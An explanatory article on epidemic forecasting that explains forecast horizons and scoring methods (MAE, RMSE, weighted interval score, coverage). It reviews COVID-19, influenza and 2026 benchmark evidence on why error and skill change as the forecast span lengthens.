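# Short-Horizon and Long-Horizon Pandemic Forecasting: Why Error Grows with the Forecast Span

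## What a forecast horizon is and how epidemic forecasts are made and scored

An epidemic forecast is a numerical prediction of something health authorities will count later, such as next week's confirmed cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Health services use these forecasts to plan staff, beds and supplies, and researchers produced far more of them during the COVID-19 pandemic than during any earlier outbreak. Many came from neural networks, which are programs with internal numbers that a computer adjusts to fit past data. Researchers often trained these networks to predict one day or one to two weeks ahead, and found much larger errors at 21 days or a month. The extra error comes partly from chance in how the epidemic spreads, partly from models that use their own earlier predictions as input, and partly from events after the forecast is made, such as a school closure or the emergence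 of a new variant.

One invented series is enough to fix the vocabulary. A town of 100,000 people reports these daily new cases, smoothed to take out weekday effects:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 | 190 | 200 | 204 | 210 |

The forecast origin is the date on which a forecaster makes a forecast, using only data up to that date. The horizon is the time from the origin to the date being forecast. If the origin is the end of day 7, a forecast of day 8 has a horizon of one day and a forecast of day 28 has a horizon of 21 days. The lookback window is the past data that the model takes as input, which in this example covers at most seven days. Papers do not always distinguish these terms. *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Kapoor,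 Ben and colleagues, 2020) uses "time horizon" for its model's seven-day lookback window, although the model forecasts one day ahead.

### Growth factor and reproduction number

The growth factor is the ratio of one day's new cases to the previous day's. In the town, it stays at about 1.10 up to day 7, so cases double every 7.3 days. It then drops to 1.07, 1.05 and 1.02, but the forecaster has no sign of this on day 7.

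Public discussion of COVID-19 focused more often on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) distinguishes the basic number R₀, which applies at the start of an epidemic when everyone is susceptible, from the number at a later time t, which changes with immunity and control measures. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, but R does not measure how fast. The UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022) gives the example of two diseases with an R of 2. One infected person takes days to infect two others with the first disease and years with the second.

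A modeller can calculate the growth factor without assuming anything about the generation time, the delay between one person's infection and the infections that person causes, but needs it to convert the growth factor to R. If every generation takes exactly T days, then R = e^(rT), where r is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, as in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* (2026). The town's growth factor of 1.10 gives an R of 1.61 if T is five days and 2.59 if T is ten. Real generation times vary from case to case, and *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the general relation, in which the same curve yields a different R for each assumed distribution of generation times.

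Both numbers reflect past transmission. The UK Health Security Agency's last estimates for England, published in December 2022, included an R between 1.0 and 1.2. They reflected transmission two to three weeks earlier, because people take time to fall ill and reach hospital. A forecaster who relies on hospital data therefore starts with information about transmission from before the forecast origin.

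### Four ways to produce a forecast

A compartmental model divides the population into groups and moves people between them by explicit equations. The groups of the SIR model are the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the removed (R, a letter that unfortunately also stands for the reproduction number). Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, a benchmark of epidemic forecasters, write the model out step by step. For a single region and a step of one day, the number of new infections is

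z = β × I × S/N

where N is the population and β the transmission rate. S then falls by z, I rises by z and falls by γI, and R rises by γI, where γ is the recovery rate. With nearly everyone susceptible, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 make the number of infectious people grow by a factor of 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.10 a day, the town's pace in its first week. R₀ is β/γ, or 1.5. (The earlier 1.61 assumed that every generation took exactly five days; in the SIR model the times scatter around five.) Growth stops without any outside change once the susceptible share has fallen to two thirds, since 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. By day 10, though, under 3% of the town has had the disease, if every infection shows up as a case. An SIR model could match the slowdown after day 7 only with a lower β.

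A recurrent neural network has no transmission equations, so whatever it captures about epidemics comes from its training data, and nothing in its structure makes a predicted wave peak and decline. It processes the lookback window one day at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each day to the next. A final layer turns the last state into a forecast. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which COVID-19 forecasters used widely, adds three "gates", small learned functions that set how much of the old state to discard, how much of the new day's input to store and how much to pass on. Kapoor and colleagues used an LSTM with a ten-day window as one of their comparison models.

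A graph neural network adds geography by treating each region as a node and linking regions between which infection plausibly spreads. Each layer combines a region's own data with its neighbours' data, so two layers also include data from neighbours of neighbours. In Kapoor and colleagues' main model, the nodes were US counties and the edges represented flows of people estimated from phone locations. At each of two steps, the model combined a county's data with data from up to 32 of its most strongly connected neighbours. Lyu and colleagues instead link regions that share a border, partly because mobility data are not public for all places and periods.

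An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, often by taking their median. The best-known one came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, describe how it worked. Any team could submit, and academic groups, companies, government agencies and private individuals did; by May 2022 the archive held forecasts from 110 models. The targets were new cases, hospital admissions and deaths, for the country and its states, with counties added for cases. Teams could predict deaths up to 20 weeks ahead and cases up to eight, while the Hub's own ensembles covered at most one to four weeks. (In September 2021 the Hub cut case forecasts beyond one week from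 its main ensemble as unreliable.)

The exact length of a weekly horizon at the Hub depended on the day a team submitted. Teams that submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020 all made their "1 week ahead" forecast for the week ending Saturday 17 October, so the target week ended five to eleven days after submission. The Hub asked for forecasts, meaning predictions of what would actually happen, which anyone could later check against the counts. A scenario projection instead gives the outcome that would follow if certain assumed conditions held, such as a particular vaccination rate.

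### What "trained to predict one day ahead" means

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model fits, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make that number smaller. Lyu and colleagues write the loss for a horizon h as an average over all the forecast origins t in the training data:

L = average over t of ℓ( f(data up to t), value at t + h )

Here f is the model and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between prediction and outcome, such as the squared difference. "Trained to predict one day ahead" means that h is 1. For the town, the average compares the prediction made on day 3 with the outcome on day 4, and so on for each later day. It never compares a prediction made on day 3 with the outcome on day 24. Two versions of a model can therefore have the same one-day loss but behave quite differently at three weeks, and the training loss does not distinguish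 them.

Kapoor and colleagues trained every model in their comparison this way. The models predicted the change in a county's cases on day t + 1. Their training data came from roughly March and April 2020, and the test covered May. For the graph network, ℓ was a squared difference of logarithms, which penalises proportional errors more evenly across large and small counties than a plain squared difference would. Lyu and colleagues instead fit a separate model for each horizon up to 28 days, which is one form of direct forecasting.

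### Two meanings of "rolling"

Epidemic papers use the word "rolling" for two procedures that have little in common.

One way to forecast several days ahead is to use each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose a simple one-day model for the town multiplies the latest count by 1.10. From day 7, it predicts 195 for day 8. Multiplying that prediction by 1.10 gives 214 for day 9, and a third step gives 236 for day 10. This method is called recursive forecasting, and the path 195, 214, 236 is a rollout. *Assessment of Regional Health Resource Carrying Capacity and Security* describes an LSTM forecast that follows this pattern, using the first 60 days of infections to predict the next days and then predicting further until it covers the whole span.

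The other method, rolling-origin evaluation, is to move the forecast origin forward through past data. The forecaster predicts 195 for day 8, then moves to day 8, takes in the reported 190 and predicts 209 for day 9, then takes in the reported 200 and predicts 220 for day 10. Each forecast here uses only reported counts and looks one day ahead, but the method works for any horizon. Lyu and colleagues retrain each model from scratch every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations and test it on the next eight origins. Cramer and colleagues point out that health departments revise old counts, sometimes substantially, so a strict version also uses the data as they stood at each origin.

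For day 10, the rollout gives 236 and the one-day forecast gives 220, while the true count is 204. A chart of "rolling forecasts" that stays close to the observed curve for a month may show thirty separate one-day forecasts, in which case it doesn't show how accurate a 30-day forecast would be.

### Scores

The three one-day forecasts with a moving origin missed by 5, 9 and 16 cases. Their mean absolute error (MAE) is the average miss, 10. Their root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, about 11. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. If the last miss had been 46 cases, the MAE would have doubled to 20, while the RMSE would have risen to about 27. RMSE therefore penalizes a model that is usually close but occasionally far off more than MAE does.

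Neither number means much without a comparison. The persistence baseline forecasts that the last observed value will continue. For days 8, 9 and 10 it gives 177, 190 and 200, with misses of 13, 10 and 4 and an MAE of 9. The growth model does worse, with an MAE of 10. Skill is accuracy relative to such a baseline at the same horizon. Its simplest measure is the ratio of the two errors, here 10/9 or 1.11, where anything above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline. Without this check, a one-day test can make a model look better than it is, as results from Kapoor and colleagues show. Their graph network's predicted case counts had a correlation of 0.9980 with the true counts, but persistence reached 0.9981. The network did better than persistence on logarithmic error, with 0.0109 against 0.0226.

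Many epidemic forecasts give ranges as well as a single number. An 80% prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome four times in five. The usual score for such forecasts is the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for the Forecast Hub's data. It builds on a score for one interval. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the interval score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, if it does. With K intervals and a median m, and with y as the outcome,

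WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + sum over k of (αₖ/2) × (interval score k) ] / (K + ½)

A lower WIS is better. Suppose that on day 7 a more cautious forecaster predicts day 14 with a median of 260 and an 80% interval from 220 to 320, and the outcome is 210. The interval is 100 wide, and the outcome lies 10 below it, which adds a penalty of 10 × 2/0.2 = 100, so the interval score is 200. The WIS is (25 + 20)/1.5 = 30. A wider interval, from 200 to 340, would have contained the outcome and given a WIS of 26. If the outcome had been exactly 260, the narrower interval would have scored better, at 6.7 against 9.3. Wide intervals therefore improve the score only when the uncertainty is real. For a forecast with no spread, the WIS is the absolute error, which is 50 here.

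The Hub's version of the WIS uses 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%, and this remains current practice. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11, and *EpiFlow* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the field's de facto standard. Papers often report a relative WIS, built from the ratios of models' average scores and scaled so that the baseline is 1. How good a relative score of 0.8 is therefore depends on the baseline. The Hub used persistence, with a spread taken from past week-to-week changes, whereas *EpiFlow* used ARIMA, a classical statistical model that predicts from recent values and recent errors.

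Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. If a forecaster issues ten 80% intervals and six contain the outcome, coverage is 60% and the intervals were too narrow. Intervals can also be too wide. In an example from the 2016/17 US influenza season, Bracher and colleagues found that the one-week-ahead 80% intervals of two models contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes. Coverage also depends on which outcomes are grouped together. *GrowthPredict*, a tutorial on fitting epidemic curves, counts over the dates of a forecast period, while *EpiFlow* counts over locations on a single date. When a new wave reaches every region at once, coverage by date can fall sharply for a few weeks even though the average over the year still looks acceptable.

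All these scores need to be averaged with care when a forecaster issues forecasts for several horizons at once. Bracher and colleagues advise looking at the average for each horizon separately, because scores at long horizons tend to vary more and can dominate a pooled average. Pooling may then make a model with excellent one-week forecasts look poor overall because its four-week forecasts are poor.

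## How fast error grows with the horizon, and how that differs from loss of skill

A forecast for next month is usually worse than one for next week, and it can be worse in three ways. Its raw error can be larger, meaning it misses by more cases or deaths. It can have less skill, meaning it loses its advantage over the persistence baseline. Its prediction intervals can also fail, so that 95% intervals contain far fewer than 95% of outcomes. In the COVID-19 record, raw error grew with the horizon almost everywhere researchers measured it, but skill and interval coverage often behaved differently.

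The town of 100,000 illustrates the difference between error and skill. From the end of day 7, the growth model keeps multiplying cases by 1.10, while the persistence forecast keeps repeating day 7's 177 cases.

| Horizon | Growth model's miss | Persistence's miss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 2 days | 14 | 23 | 0.6 |
| 3 days | 32 | 27 | 1.2 |
| 7 days | 135 | 33 | 4.1 |

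The errors of the model and the persistence forecast both grow, and by the third day the model has no skill left. If cases had kept growing by 10% a day, they would have reached 345 on day 14. The model would then have been exactly right, persistence would have missed by 168, and the model would have gained skill with every extra day.

### Why the baseline also gets worse

Persistence forecasts no change, so its error at horizon h is simply the amount by which the series has changed since the forecast origin:

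error(h) = | value at t + h − value at t |

How fast the error of a no-change forecast grows depends on the series. If weekly changes are independent and of the same typical size (a random walk), the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it doubles between one week and four. If cases grow by a steady factor g per day, the error after h days is the current count times (g^h − 1). With the town's early growth factor of 1.10, that is 95% of the current count after one week and more than 13 times the current count after four. Around a peak, the error can shrink as the horizon lengthens, because a series that rises and then falls returns to its earlier value.

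A model keeps its skill if its error grows at the same rate as the baseline's, and gains skill if it grows more slowly. A chart of raw error against horizon therefore can't show whether a model's long-horizon forecasts are useful.

### US deaths: larger errors and more skill

The largest body of evidence on deaths comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models, including the Hub's ensemble and its persistence baseline, on weekly deaths over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Averaged over the states, the weighted interval score (WIS) came out as follows:

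| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average WIS | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Number of models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |
| Average WIS of those models | 24.9 to 34.3 | 39.9 to 65.2 |

Every model was less accurate at four weeks than at one, but the baseline deteriorated faster than most. Its error score rose by 96%, close to the doubling that a random walk would give, while the teams' error rose by about 76%. The best score was 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below it at four. The Hub's ensemble scored worse than the baseline in three weeks when forecasting one week ahead, and in none when forecasting four weeks ahead.

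Two teams regularly forecast all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, and their average WIS at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times its value at one week. (The paper's abstract gives three to five times.) Most of this growth came in the first eight weeks, since Cramer, Ray and colleagues found no clear overall difference between eight weeks and 20. The intervals got wider with the horizon, which raises the WIS by itself, but penalties for forecasts that were too low added the most. The models gave too little probability to deaths rising again.

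These multiples depend heavily on what is measured. Friedman, Liu and colleagues compared international models of COVID-19 mortality in 2020 using percentage error, which rose from 1.8% at one week to 24.6% at twelve. That is a nearly 14-fold increase, over a shorter span than the Hub's 20 weeks. Neither multiple measures skill on its own.

Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, put the Hub's death forecasts up against a different opponent. Their benchmark fits a quadratic curve to the last five weekly totals of cumulative US deaths and extends it, with the one restriction that the total may not fall. They compared it with eight teams that submitted every week from June 2020 to March 2021, and with the Hub's ensemble. The spread of the errors (their standard deviation, in deaths) grew at very different rates:

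| Horizon | Quadratic benchmark | Hub ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2,211 | 3,246 |
| 2 weeks | 5,022 | 4,460 |
| 3 weeks | 8,842 | 5,563 |
| 4 weeks | 13,860 | 7,286 |

Coroneo and colleagues assessed such differences with the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average weekly difference between two forecasters' losses is too far from zero to be chance. Errors became much more volatile in November 2020, so the researchers tested the two halves of the period separately, with 20 weeks in each and critical values suited to such small samples. No team beat the benchmark at one week in either half, and many did significantly worse. At three and four weeks in the first half, the ensemble, a compartmental model from the University of Massachusetts and a deep learning model from Georgia Tech were all significantly better than the benchmark. In the second half, the ensemble was still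 ahead at those horizons, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Many people would expect the opposite, and the result is partly due to the benchmark. Fitting a quadratic curve to cumulative deaths amounts to fitting a straight line to weekly deaths. If the slope of that line is wrong by b deaths per week, the cumulative total is wrong by b after one week, 3b after two, 6b after three and 10b after four. A forecaster can therefore beat this benchmark at four weeks without being very good. But the Hub's own comparison used a persistence baseline, which doesn't extrapolate a trend, and more models beat that baseline too at the longer horizon than at the shorter one, so the pattern isn't just an artefact of the quadratic curve.

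A plausible explanation is that, at one week, a model has little room to improve on a baseline that assumes no change. Next week's reported deaths are usually close to this week's, and much of the remaining error is reporting noise that no model can predict, such as a state adding a backlog of old deaths. Over four weeks, the epidemic itself has time to grow or shrink, and a model that gets the direction right can outperform the baseline.

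### Cases: skill that ran out sooner

Deaths are easier to predict than cases because they lag infections by weeks, and the forecasting record for cases looks much worse. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* allows a direct comparison of the two. The researchers deposited their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, and followed 13 teams through the start of the second wave until 19 December. A number of models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but they did so for cases only at shorter horizons, which means that skill in forecasting cases fell as the horizon grew.

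In September 2021 the US Hub dropped the longer case forecasts from its main ensemble, which fits that result. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. They call these state-level forecasts in their abstract, but about 9.4 million were for counties and only 280,000 for states and territories. Seven of 22 teams' models beat persistence at the state level, and 11 did so nationally. Those relative scores are averages over all four horizons, so they can't show in which week a model's advantage ended. Lopez and colleagues do report raw WIS and interval coverage by horizon, and both were worse at four weeks than at one.

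### Surges and declines

Averages over a whole pandemic also hide the fact that error grows much faster in some phases than in others. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied a model from the University of Texas whose forecasts helped to shape restrictions in the Austin area. It had issued forecasts on 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022. They called an outcome "rising" on a given date if its average daily percentage change over 14 days was above zero, and "falling" otherwise. Then they regressed the error (forecast minus outcome) on that label. The average errors that follow from their estimates are:

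| Days ahead | Hospitalisations, falling | Hospitalisations, rising | Intensive care, falling | Intensive care, rising | Deaths, falling | Deaths, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 29 | 12 | 17 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 21 | 39 | 11 | 22 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 25 | 63 | 11 | 30 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 43 | 169 | 15 | 74 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The average error in the hospitalisation forecasts roughly doubled between one day and 20 days ahead during declines, and grew almost sixfold during surges. These are signed averages, in which forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low, so the average size of the errors must have been at least this large. All the averages are positive, which means the model's forecasts were too high on average, and the excess was largest when hospitalisations were already rising. The growth model in the town also forecasts too high after day 7. This bias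 isn't universal, because in the waves that Cramer, Ray and colleagues examined, death forecasts were generally too low while deaths rose and too high while they fell.

The evidence doesn't support Sudhakar and colleagues' claim that the compartmental framework is to blame, or their extension of it to every model built from such equations. They examined one model and didn't compare it with a baseline or another type of model, and the phase of the epidemic explained only 12% of the variation in hospitalisation errors at 20 days. Among the Hub's death forecasts, the University of Massachusetts compartmental model had an average WIS 37% lower than that of persistence, after adjustment for the difficulty of its targets, and only the ensemble did better.

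### When prediction intervals fail

A forecast's intervals can be well calibrated even when the forecast has no skill. The Hub's persistence baseline for deaths has no skill by definition, yet its 50% intervals, based on past weekly changes, contained 51% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 88%, which was better coverage than most of the models achieved.

Coverage doesn't have to fall as error grows if the intervals widen fast enough. For most of the death models in the Hub, coverage changed little between one week and four, although error rose by about three quarters. Stable coverage was sometimes poor, however. One model's 95% intervals contained only 31% of outcomes, and only the ensemble came close to the stated level for both its 50% and 95% intervals.

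The forecasts were less reliable when people most needed them than the averages suggest. Cramer, Ray and colleagues examined four waves separately. In Florida and North Dakota, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan, at least 95% did, but the intervals were very wide. In general, the shortfall in coverage and the bias were both larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

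Case forecasts failed more badly, and sometimes at every horizon. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes across the states and territories even one week ahead. Lopez and colleagues note that in January 2021 and again in December 2021, national forecasts diverged so far from the reported numbers that only the one-week intervals contained them. The last set that the CDC published, in December 2021 as the Omicron variant spread, missed the outcomes in most places at all four horizons. The CDC then stopped posting case forecasts. Although its intervals were unreliable, the four-week ensemble had skill over the whole period, with a better average WIS than persistence for the country, the states and the counties.

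Influenza forecasts after the pandemic's peak had the same weakness. The CDC has run an open forecasting challenge called FluSight since the 2013–14 season. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, scored its forecasts of weekly hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead. The table gives the lowest coverage that the ensemble's 95% intervals reached in any single week:

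| Season | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 75% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 29% | 15% |

Admissions rose early and steeply in the second season, reaching 26,600 a week in early December 2022. Many states rose together, so a single misjudgement about timing put most of the intervals in the wrong place. The ensemble's average WIS was still 23% better than the baseline's that season, compared with 18% better the season before, when coverage was much better. Mathis and colleagues also state that "forecast skill" fell at longer horizons, but they measure skill with both raw and relative WIS, so that statement alone doesn't establish that the advantage over persistence shrank.

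More recent results suggest that better intervals are possible, but they mostly pool the horizons. The method in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* produced intervals for US COVID-19 data with roughly the stated coverage when pooled over horizons of one to four weeks. Pooling could hide intervals that are too wide at one week and too narrow at four. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* covers influenza ensembles that adjust each member model's weight using its results in recent weeks. For the states in 2023–24, the 95% intervals from every such ensemble had coverage closer to 95% than those from the unweighted ensemble.

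Influpaint, a neural network described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, also did well on the two latest influenza seasons with published scores. It treats a season as a partly finished picture and fills in the missing weeks. Its 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, whereas the FluSight ensemble's coverage fell from 86% to 76%. On total WIS, its best configuration would have ranked fifth of 32 and eighth of 42, ahead of the ensemble both times. However, the researchers produced these forecasts after the seasons had ended, while the ensemble forecast in real time. FluSight has meanwhile moved to shorter horizons, asking for forecasts one, two and three weeks ahead in 2024–25, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*.

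### Benchmarks from 2026

The hubs included models of every kind, and each team chose its own data and updated its model as it liked. Benchmarks lack the realism of live forecasting, but they test many models, most of them neural networks, on the same data under the same rules.

Some studies can show only that error grows with the horizon. *MiCA* (Guo, Deng and Shen, 2026) tests an add-on to forecasting models that passes information between regions according to how people move between them. On daily COVID-19 deaths in 49 US states, the models took the past seven days as input, and the horizon was extended from seven days to 42. Error rose with the horizon for every method. The add-on still reduced error at 42 days, and in some cases it helped more at long horizons than at short ones. But the comparison has no persistence baseline, so it doesn't show whether any of the 42-day forecasts were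 better than repeating the last count.

Lyu and colleagues made that comparison central to SPATIALEPIBENCH. They tested 11 methods that use links between neighbouring regions. Eight came from general forecasting, especially of road traffic, and three were designed for epidemics. They also tested persistence and two methods that treat each region alone, ARIMA and DLinear (a small linear model that separates trend from seasonal pattern). The 11 datasets, mostly from the United States, cover cases, deaths, hospital admissions, doctor visits and test results. Nine are daily and two are weekly. Each model received the last 12 observations as input, and the longest horizon was four weeks for both daily and weekly data.

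The main measure was the win rate, the share of individual predictions that came closer to the truth than persistence did. From one day to a month ahead, every method's win rate was below 50%, and most methods also had a higher root mean squared error than persistence. On these data, most neural forecasters had no advantage over persistence even at one day, which contradicts the usual account that they are good at short range and then lose their advantage.

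On US influenza data up to 2019, all the methods did worse than persistence at one week, but some did slightly better at four weeks. The Hub's death forecasts showed a similar pattern. On daily COVID-19 doctor visits, no method clearly beat persistence at any horizon, and the results at seven, 14 and 28 days were erratic, probably because weekday effects dominated the data.

Lyu and colleagues used hindsight to mark periods of significant increase in each region and scored them separately. In these periods, all but two methods did significantly worse than persistence, with errors up to 12% higher, even though a forecast of no change must be too low while cases climb. All the methods strongly underpredicted, which suggests that their forecasts often reverted towards ordinary levels during a rise. In a month-long COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri around New Year, several methods forecast only a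 small increase seven days ahead, and others picked up the outbreak only near its end.

The test probably put the networks at a disadvantage in two ways. The training window had 100 observations, including 20 set aside to choose between versions. That is little more than three months of daily data, often too short to contain one complete wave. The data also included zeros and outliers, many of them caused by late or batched reporting. When the researchers left these out, the error of many methods fell by 10 to 25%, and on US cases the best-adjusted versions beat persistence at nearly every horizon.

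They also used TusoAI, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program and keeps the changes that help, to try to write a better one. It had 24 hours, a budget of $20 and a small language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, and it tuned its program on the influenza data alone. The resulting program beat persistence on six of the 11 datasets. TusoAI had tried more than 250 ways of using the map of neighbouring regions, but the gains came from other changes, and removing all the spatial code often made the forecasts more accurate.

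Panja, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCastBench*, report almost the reverse. They ran 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue and measles. The horizons were seven, 14 and 30 days for daily data, four, eight and 12 weeks for weekly data, and six, 12 and 24 months for monthly data. Persistence had the highest median error at short, medium and long horizons. TimesFM and Chronos-2 had the lowest. Both are foundation models, large networks trained in advance on time series from many fields so that they can forecast a new series without further training. Their lead was clearest at the long horizons. Simpler methods such as random forests came close to them at short horizons but fell behind at longer ones, while LSTMs were middling and inconsistent.

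Foundation models can't be the whole reason for the disagreement, because both benchmarks included DLinear, which beat persistence less than half the time in one and had a lower median error than persistence in the other. The choice of forecast origins may matter more. Lyu and colleagues average over many successive origins, whereas Panja and colleagues describe theirs as a fixed-origin protocol. With one origin per dataset, the persistence forecast depends entirely on the last day before it. If that day is a Sunday on which few laboratories report, the forecast will be too low for the whole month. Persistence is at a further disadvantage on the monthly series, because a count from the peak of a dengue season is a poor guide to the level six months later, and a model that has learned the seasons will easily beat it.

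The foundation models' lead could also come partly from training data that covers the test period. TimesFM dates from 2024 and Chronos-2 from 2025, after most of the test series end. If either model was trained on pandemic data, it may have learned something about what happened after the forecast origin, and its long-range scores would then overstate how well it could forecast a new epidemic.

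## Why an epidemic gets harder to predict even when conditions stay the same

Error would grow with the horizon even if policy, behaviour and the virus stayed the same after the forecast origin, because forecasters never know an epidemic's growth rate exactly and because who infects whom depends partly on chance. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. Better data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but data about the past can't remove the effect of chance events that haven't happened yet.

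### A growth rate that is slightly wrong

Suppose cases in the town of 100,000 keep growing by a factor of 1.10 a day, which is a growth rate (the natural logarithm of the factor) of about 0.095 a day. If a forecaster overestimates this rate by 0.02, the forecast for h days ahead is too high by a factor of e^(0.02h).

| Horizon | Rate 0.02 too high | Rate 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% above the truth | 2% below |
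| 7 days | 15% above | 13% below |
| 14 days | 32% above | 24% below |
| 21 days | 52% above | 34% below |
| 28 days | 75% above | 43% below |

A mistake of this size is easy to make. If chance moves each daily count up or down by about 10%, the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of seven daily counts has a standard error of 0.019. With 14 days of data, the standard error falls below 0.007, which corresponds to an error of about 20% in a 28-day forecast. But the extra week helps only if the growth rate was the same in both weeks.

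Unlike an error in the growth rate, an error in the current number of cases does not grow in percentage terms. If the forecaster has the right growth rate but starts from a count that is 10% too low, the forecast is 10% too low at every horizon.

### Chance, even when the growth rate is known

A simple model isolates the effect of chance:

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + shock

Here x is the number of daily cases, a is the growth factor, and the shock is a random number that averages zero and has the same typical size every day. The forecaster knows a exactly. The best forecast for h days ahead is then a^h times today's count, and its error is the sum of all the shocks in between, each multiplied by a once for every day that has passed since. If the shocks are independent, the spread of that error (its standard deviation), in multiples of the one-day spread, is

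√(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(h−1)))

| Horizon | a = 0.95 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 days | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 14 days | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 21 days | 3.0 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 28 days | 3.1 | 5.3 | 11.8 |

With a = 1, old shocks keep their size, as in any random walk. With a = 1.05, every shock grows along with the epidemic. With a = 0.95, old shocks fade, and the spread never exceeds 3.2 however long the horizon.

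As a percentage of the expected count, however, the spread is larger in the shrinking epidemic. After 21 days, the expected count has fallen to 34% of its starting value with a = 0.95 and risen to 279% with a = 1.05. If a typical shock is 1% of the starting count, the spread at 21 days is about 9% of the expected count in the shrinking epidemic and 3% in the growing one.

Shocks in a real epidemic vary in size because they come from individual infections. In *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022) used a branching process, a model in which each infected person infects a random number of others at random times. They proved that uncertainty about the epidemic's size on one date contributes to the uncertainty on later dates. In a simulated epidemic with two waves and exactly known parameters, the second wave was smaller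 on average but more uncertain, because the uncertainty accumulated during the first wave carried over. This happened without superspreading, in which a few people infect far more others than most do.

Penn and colleagues conclude that forecasts that leave out chance greatly understate the risk of a very large epidemic. Their two historical examples suggest that the size of this error depends on when the forecast starts, because chance matters most while few people are infected. For the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Hong Kong, they started the forecast at day 60, and adding chance made the uncertainty 1.3 times larger. For COVID-19 in the United Kingdom, they simulated the epidemic from its start on 31 January 2020 and found that it could have caused more than four times as many deaths by 16 March as it did.

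Chance in the first few infections mostly changes an epidemic's timing. *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (2023) reports 100,000 simulations of an SIR epidemic that included chance. The exponential growth rate and the shape of the curve around the peak stayed close to those of the ordinary SIR equations, but the date of the peak varied because epidemics that took off slowly also peaked late. At the town's growth factor of 1.10, a one-week delay roughly halves the count on any given day of the growth phase. A forecast made before the first case could therefore have the right shape and still be wrong by a factor of two on most dates. By the time the town reports 177 cases a day, the data already reflect that early chance, and the uncertain growth rate is probably the larger problem.

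### Delays between infection and the count

An infected person may take days to develop symptoms and get tested, and the result may take more days to reach the official count. Hospital admission usually comes later, and death later still, and both also take time to be reported. In *Learning from the past*, Morel, Morel and Alvarez (2023) study a forecasting method that searches for similar past case curves. They note that their international data gave cases and deaths by date of report, not by date of test or death.

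These delays mean that part of the future is already settled at the forecast origin. Suppose, purely for illustration, that infections reach the case count after two to ten days and fatal infections reach the death count after ten to 30 days, with every delay in those ranges equally likely. If the number of new infections per day is constant, the share of each future count that comes from people who are already infected is:

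| Horizon | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 38% | 100% |
| 14 days | 0% | 80% |
| 21 days | 0% | 45% |
| 28 days | 0% | 10% |

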